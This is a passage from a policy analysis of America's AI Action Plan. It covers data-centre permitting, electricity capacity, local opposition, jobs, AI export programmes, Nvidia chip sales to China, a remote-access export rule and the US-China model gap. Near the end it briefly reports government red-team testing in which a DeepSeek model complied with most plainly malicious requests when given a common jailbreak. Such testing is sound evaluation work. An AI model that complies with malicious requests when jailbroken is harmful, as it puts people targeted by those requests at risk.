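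The best counterargument is that money is the wrong measure. If electricity is the bottleneck, one unapproved power line can hold up a company with $200 billion to spend, and a small federal change could release a great deal of private investment. PORTS partly fits this argument, because the government supplied some of the land, coordinated the reviews and is helping to fund the gas plants. But the customer is OpenAI, and Nvidia is supporting the financing with a guarantee capped at $105 billion, which it would have to pay only if OpenAI defaulted or became insolvent. The government may have influenced where the campus went and how soon it will open, but it did not create the demand.

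A fair test would compare how long similar projects inside and outside FAST-41 take to get from first application to first electricity. With only two early cases, that isn't yet possible.

Congress has since gone further than the executive order could, with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. The act tightens deadlines for reviews, exempts projects with limited federal involvement from NEPA and generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge an approval. The House passed it by 249 votes to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). It is the most durable step so far towards the plan's infrastructure aims, because only Congress can repeal it, whereas a later president could revoke the order. It came too late to have affected anything already built.

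### Has American energy capacity "stagnated"?

America's AI Action Plan says that American energy capacity "has stagnated since the 1970s", which is wrong if it refers to electricity. Capacity, the most that power plants can produce at one moment, roughly doubled from about 580 gigawatts in 1980 to more than 1,200 in 2024, according to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. Generation, the electricity that plants produce over a year, rose from about 2.3 trillion kilowatt-hours to 4.3 trillion.

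Electricity generation did stagnate, but only from about 2007. It then stayed close to 4.1 trillion kilowatt-hours a year for some fifteen years, partly because buildings and appliances became more efficient, so utilities had little reason to expand quickly. That is now a problem because demand is expected to grow much faster. E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid* reports that Bank of America expected data centres to help push demand up by 2.5 per cent a year over the next decade, almost five times the rate from 2014 to 2024. At that rate, demand would be 28 per cent higher after ten years.

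The signatories were right about China, which added roughly 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, the last full year before the plan, while the United States added about 49, according to the two countries' energy agencies. That ratio of nearly nine to one overstates the difference, because more than four-fifths of the Chinese additions were wind and solar, which produce less over a year than the same capacity of nuclear power. China's increase in electricity generation that year was closer to five times the American increase. This is still a very large lead, though China can't use it for AI without enough advanced chips.

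The comparison is also awkward for the administration because China's lead in new capacity comes mostly from wind and solar, which Trump has tried to hold back. He froze new federal approvals for wind projects in January 2025, and a judge ruled the freeze unlawful that December. His July 2025 budget law brought forward the end of tax credits for wind and solar. Order 14318 lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources", but not wind or solar.

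The administration's case for dispatchable plants, which an operator can turn on when needed, is reasonable. Data centres run through windless nights, and grid operators have to plan for those nights. But this is a better argument for adding gas and nuclear plants than for obstructing other sources. Solar panels and batteries made up about four-fifths of the capacity added in the United States in 2024, according to the EIA, while the first gas plant for PORTS is not due to start operating until the third quarter of 2028. If the goal is speed, it makes little sense to discourage the sources that developers are already building.

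The new permitting law may correct some of this. It makes permits harder for any administration to withdraw, and supporters told Blum that wind and solar could gain the most from the law because they depend on new power lines from remote areas. The law also speeds up gas pipelines and gas plants, which is one reason most environmental groups opposed it.

### Bills, pollution and local votes

The public has quickly turned against data centres. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports polling in which 71 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42 per cent a year earlier. A Pew survey in September put opposition lower, at about 60 per cent.

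Data centres may raise household electricity bills. When a utility builds lines or power plants for a new data centre, it can spread the cost across all its customers, and households may be left paying if the data centre uses less power than it promised. But a large, steady customer can also lower bills by sharing the fixed costs of a grid that has spare capacity, so the effect differs from place to place. The average household price of electricity rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2024, according to the EIA, but part of that rise came from fuel costs and repairs to ageing networks.

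The administration has responded with a new law that requires data centres to bear all the transmission costs assigned to them and gives FERC 90 days to propose rules for sharing grid costs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). AEP Ohio says that PORTS will pay for its own transmission. How well the law protects households depends on how regulators assign the costs, and data centres could still bid up the price of electricity itself. The White House projects that the law could cut household bills by up to $366 a year, according to EconoTimes' *Trump signs law to change US energy project permitting* (2026), but that figure is a maximum, not an expected saving.

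Concerns about pollution are harder to answer. BloombergNEF, an energy research group, calculated in November that if developers completed every gas plant now planned for a data centre site, emissions from American electricity would rise by about 10 per cent from their 2025 level. Developers will probably not build them all. In the summer the Environmental Protection Agency also relaxed some rules on the pollutants that cause acid rain, exempting gas plants that serve data centres without connecting to the grid. The exemption makes these plants quicker to build, but people living nearby are exposed to the pollution.

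Water may be the easier problem to solve with engineering. OpenAI says PORTS will recirculate its cooling water and, once the system is filled, use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. The company has promised to publish a projection when the design is final. However, saving water by cooling with air instead of evaporation generally takes more electricity.

Opponents have had more effect on construction than any federal programme described here. Community opposition blocked or delayed at least 106 data centres in the first half of 2026, according to Liu and colleagues, who cite the monitor Data Center Watch. These projects represented about $198 billion of planned investment, although the delayed ones may still go ahead. In November voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centres, including at least 17 outright bans.

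The permitting law reduces some state powers over water quality and power lines but leaves most zoning powers unchanged. It also offers local governments technical help in assessing projects, which may reassure some of them. The plan treats permission to build as mainly a federal problem, which was already doubtful in July 2025 and is less true now. Electricity is still a serious constraint, but a developer with a power supply and every federal permit can now lose a local vote.

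### The promise to workers

Construction jobs are part of the administration's case to these communities, and they are why the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, backed the permitting law. In March the developers at PORTS promised more than 10,000 construction jobs and 2,000 permanent ones. By August the figures were about 35,000 and 2,500. The 35,000 figure covers the whole six-year programme, so that many people won't necessarily work there at once. The permanent jobs matter in a poor rural county, but they are few for a project of this size.

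The plan's larger promise is that AI will improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". But its recommendations also allow for job losses. They call on the Labor Department to fund rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, and to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to study the effects and plan for a range of outcomes. These precautions are sensible because the promise may not hold.

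The department has announced about $50 million in retraining grants, published a framework for teaching AI skills and opened a website for AI apprenticeships. If retraining cost $5,000 a person, the grants would cover about 10,000 people. The Wilson Center's review doesn't mention the hub among the department's results and lists getting the grants to workers as a remaining task.

The hub's work would be useful now, because the employment figures are worrying and hard to interpret. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather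 than layoffs, and identifies AI as a possible cause.

These figures are evidence against any claim that office work is growing as usual, but they can't show how much of the change AI caused. The decline began only months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had reorganised around AI, interest rates were rising, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also assumes that the old trend would have continued. However, a low count of layoffs doesn't rule out harm from AI, because its main effect may be that graduates can't find a first job.

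To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow similar companies over time and see whether those that adopted AI hired fewer people than those that did not. The Census Bureau already asks businesses about their use of AI, and the plan recommended using that survey to study job creation, displacement and wages.

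## Selling American AI abroad and limiting China's access to chips

The plan's international pillar has two main aims. The first is for American companies to sell their chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American "AI alliance". The second is to keep adversaries, above all China, from getting advanced compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. The White House treats these as parts of one strategy to turn an American lead into a lasting alliance and stop rivals from "free-riding" on it.

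Selling American AI abroad can conflict with limiting China's access to chips. A data centre in Malaysia might use Nvidia chips to serve local banks, which is the kind of export the plan wants, but also rent them to a Chinese AI developer. Checks that catch the developer also add delay and expense for the banks, which may then choose another supplier. The plan adds to the friction by asking allies to copy American export controls and suggesting tariffs on those that sell China what American companies are barred from selling.

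### From proposal to sale

Executive Order 14320 created a Commerce Department programme to promote exports of full-stack AI packages, which combine American hardware, data services, models, security and applications. A foreign ministry or company can then buy a working system instead of assembling one. Bundling also serves the plan's larger aim of spreading American AI, because a country that buys only American chips can run free Chinese models on them.

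To apply, companies form a consortium with an "anchor member" that leads the bid, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). They could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports 78 applications. The commerce secretary chooses among them after consulting the secretaries of state, war and energy and the director of OSTP, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

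On 16 November the department named the first 33 packages, a little over 40% of the number of applications. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, explains that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". When a buyer chooses one, American officials help the consortium deal with the buyer's government, review its export licences faster and give it priority referrals for federal financing.

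A referral does not guarantee financing. The plan names the Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods, and the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in developing countries, but each still has to decide whether a project is worth backing. The department's official notice offers its support only "subject to applicable law", CyberScoop reported. The consortium also needs a customer, a contract and, for advanced chips going to some countries, an export licence. So far, the 33 selections are only approved proposals. In early December, less than three weeks after the selections, it was too soon to expect the financed contracts that the Wilson Center wants to see.

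Even signed contracts would not prove that the programme works, since companies might have pursued the same deals without it. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve such deals. They want the administration to treat it as economic statecraft and back sales because they serve American foreign policy.

Salesforce, the business software company that leads one of the 33 consortia, shows why they worry. It told Stan's outlet that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Salesforce was selling abroad long before it had any help from an embassy, though it may welcome that help.

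The programme's next phase could make the problem worse. Since 30 November companies have been able to apply for support for a single deal, without offering the full stack. This suits buyers who want only part of a system, but a company is most likely to apply for a deal it is already close to winning. Federal help could matter more in poorer countries, where a buyer may lack credit and a Chinese supplier may offer a state loan. A useful test of the programme would be how many contracts go to buyers who had a serious Chinese offer, or who could not have paid without American financing.

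### Pax Silica and the Qatar deal

The State Department runs a separate effort called Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They agreed to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres.

The sums are modest so far. In August 2026 the department said it was seeking to commit up to $50 million to a system for certifying where AI goods come from and speeding up their shipment, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). A trial will start with Panama's ports and customs bodies. Such a system could serve both of the pillar's aims, since a shipment with a reliable record is quicker to clear and harder to divert. But it tracks goods only in transit, and the wrong customer can still gain use of a chip after it is delivered.

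A much larger agreement came from direct talks between governments. On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate there.

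The department expects exports worth tens of billions of dollars, but it has only permitted sales up to a ceiling, and Qatar may buy fewer chips than that. The department also presents the agreement as a result of Trump's economic deal with Qatar in May 2025, two months before the plan appeared, so the agreement can't be credited entirely to the plan. American operators would control two-thirds of the chips, which would make security easier to enforce but leave Qatar with less of the independence that governments often want from a national AI system.

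### Nvidia's sales to China

The plan describes denying adversaries advanced compute as a matter of national security. Yet days before its release, the administration told Nvidia it could resume selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier export limits. Officials had stopped those sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence. In August Trump announced that, as a condition of the sales, Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of the revenue.

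In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance by the measure in American export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of sensitive technology, set the terms in January 2026. It considers each application separately. Nvidia may send China no more than half the volume it sells to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the seller must check who will use them. The government collects 25 per cent as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

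House records list licences for the sale of more than 879,000 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Fewer may have been shipped, as Beijing has at times told Chinese companies not to buy. The number approved is nearly three times the ceiling for Qatar, which is supposed to be a partner, but chip counts are an imperfect comparison because a newer chip can do the work of several older ones.

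Supporters of chip sales to China argue that they keep the country dependent on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Programmers write AI software for a particular family of chips, and moving it to another takes work. A sale by Nvidia may also take a customer from Huawei, its main Chinese rival, along with money that Huawei would have spent on designing better chips.

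Opponents reply that the sales give away the American lead, because Chinese developers lack compute more than anything else. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Each H200 adds to what a Chinese company can train this year. It is much less certain that the sales will make China dependent on American chips, because the Chinese government means to replace them and has every reason to stop buying them once it can.

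In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and promoted domestic chips. This supports opponents of the sales, who doubt that selling chips to China will keep it dependent on American technology. But it also limits the harm from allowing sales, because companies can't train AI models on chips they don't buy. To settle the argument, Congress would need to know how many chips have arrived in China and who is using them.

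### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The plan also called for tighter enforcement of the limits that remained. It recommended that officials explore using features that reveal a chip's location, work with intelligence agencies on smuggling, and control more of the components inside chip-making machines. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers will not install it, though it may help legitimate data centres prove that they follow the rules.

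The biggest change concerned remote access to chips, which the plan did not mention. Export controls had focused on where chips went, so a Chinese company that could not import them could rent time on them over the internet from a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, is meant to close this gap.

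Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial systems that recommend products or posts. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

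"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. About 760 H200s would reach the threshold, which is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips or more that developers use to train frontier models.

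It applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one, so a customer could still rent a little computing power from each of many unconnected sites. This would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it might be good enough for running a trained one. Data centres must also find out who ultimately owns their customers, which is difficult when a customer has deliberately hidden its owners.

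The rule shows how selling American AI abroad can conflict with limiting China's access to chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts American companies there if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia could install without one. Singapore faces the new requirement despite being one of the first partners in Pax Silica. BIS also warns that it may impose import restrictions or stricter export rules on countries that tolerate evasion.

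Governments choosing between American and Chinese suppliers will probably see all this as a drawback of buying American. It is still less burdensome than President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a tiered licensing system for the whole world. BIS never enforced that rule and has now formally repealed it.

News reports link the new rule to a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November, less than a week after his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation) became public, according to CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal*, which calls her a suspected Chinese spy. She became managing director of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in 2023. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that she helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that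 some of the chips may have gone to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that investigators also suspect Megaspeed of selling Chinese companies remote access, which the rule restricts.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but the idea was older, as the title of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* indicates. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The scandal probably explains the rule's mid-November timing more than its contents. None of the rule's main provisions covers the chip-making components that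 the plan proposed controlling.

### How far ahead are American models?

The value of keeping chips from China depends partly on how large the American lead is. CAISI measures that lead by giving Chinese and American models the same tasks instead of relying on their developers' figures. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The gap was especially large in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. In 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in fields from mathematics to cybersecurity and put it about eight months behind the most advanced models.

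CAISI is part of an administration that wants the United States to lead in AI, so an outside estimate is useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the capabilities of AI models, calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The two estimates agree fairly well, although both compare only released models.

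America's lead of seven or eight months is real, but small given how many more chips and how much more money its companies have. This doesn't show that export controls have failed, because nobody knows how close Chinese developers would be if they had been able to buy chips freely. How much the lead matters also depends on what the AI is for. In a race to AGI, eight months might decide the outcome, but a ministry that wants software to sort tax returns may accept a model that is eight months behind if it is cheap or free.

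### Free Chinese models, and the plan's forecast about risk

Chinese companies compete on those terms with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The plan called for America to have "leading open models founded on American values" and noted that such models could become global standards. In November 2025 researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads over the previous year and American developers for just under 16 per cent. The strongest open-weight models are still Chinese a year later.

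Downloads are an imperfect measure because they don't show how much people use a model or what they pay for the computers that run it. Someone who runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in an American company's cloud is using both countries' technology, which complicates a policy that defines winning as having the world run on the American stack.

The plan's recommendations were never likely to change the situation much. They would help researchers and start-ups get computing power and encourage small businesses to adopt open models, but they let developers decide whether to release one. OpenAI published two open-weight models within two weeks of the plan's release, but the leading American companies earn their money mainly by charging for access to closed models, so they have little reason to give away their best.

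Open models are also relevant to the plan's forecast that risks in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have in the near future. If that means within a year, the measured American lead supports the forecast for general ability. The forecast may not hold for every dangerous skill, because CAISI found larger gaps in some fields, including cybersecurity.

In another respect the forecast is too mild, because a Chinese model that catches up in ability may have weaker safeguards. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Washington could restrict access to Anthropic's system in June 2026 because the company still controlled it, but nobody can restrict a model that way once thousands of people have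 downloaded it.

Anthropic's leaders warned the White House about Mythos in March 2026. If Chinese models lag by eight months, one of similar ability would have been due in November. CAISI could test this forecast by giving the newest Chinese models the same cyberattack tasks it gives American ones and publishing how long they took to catch up.
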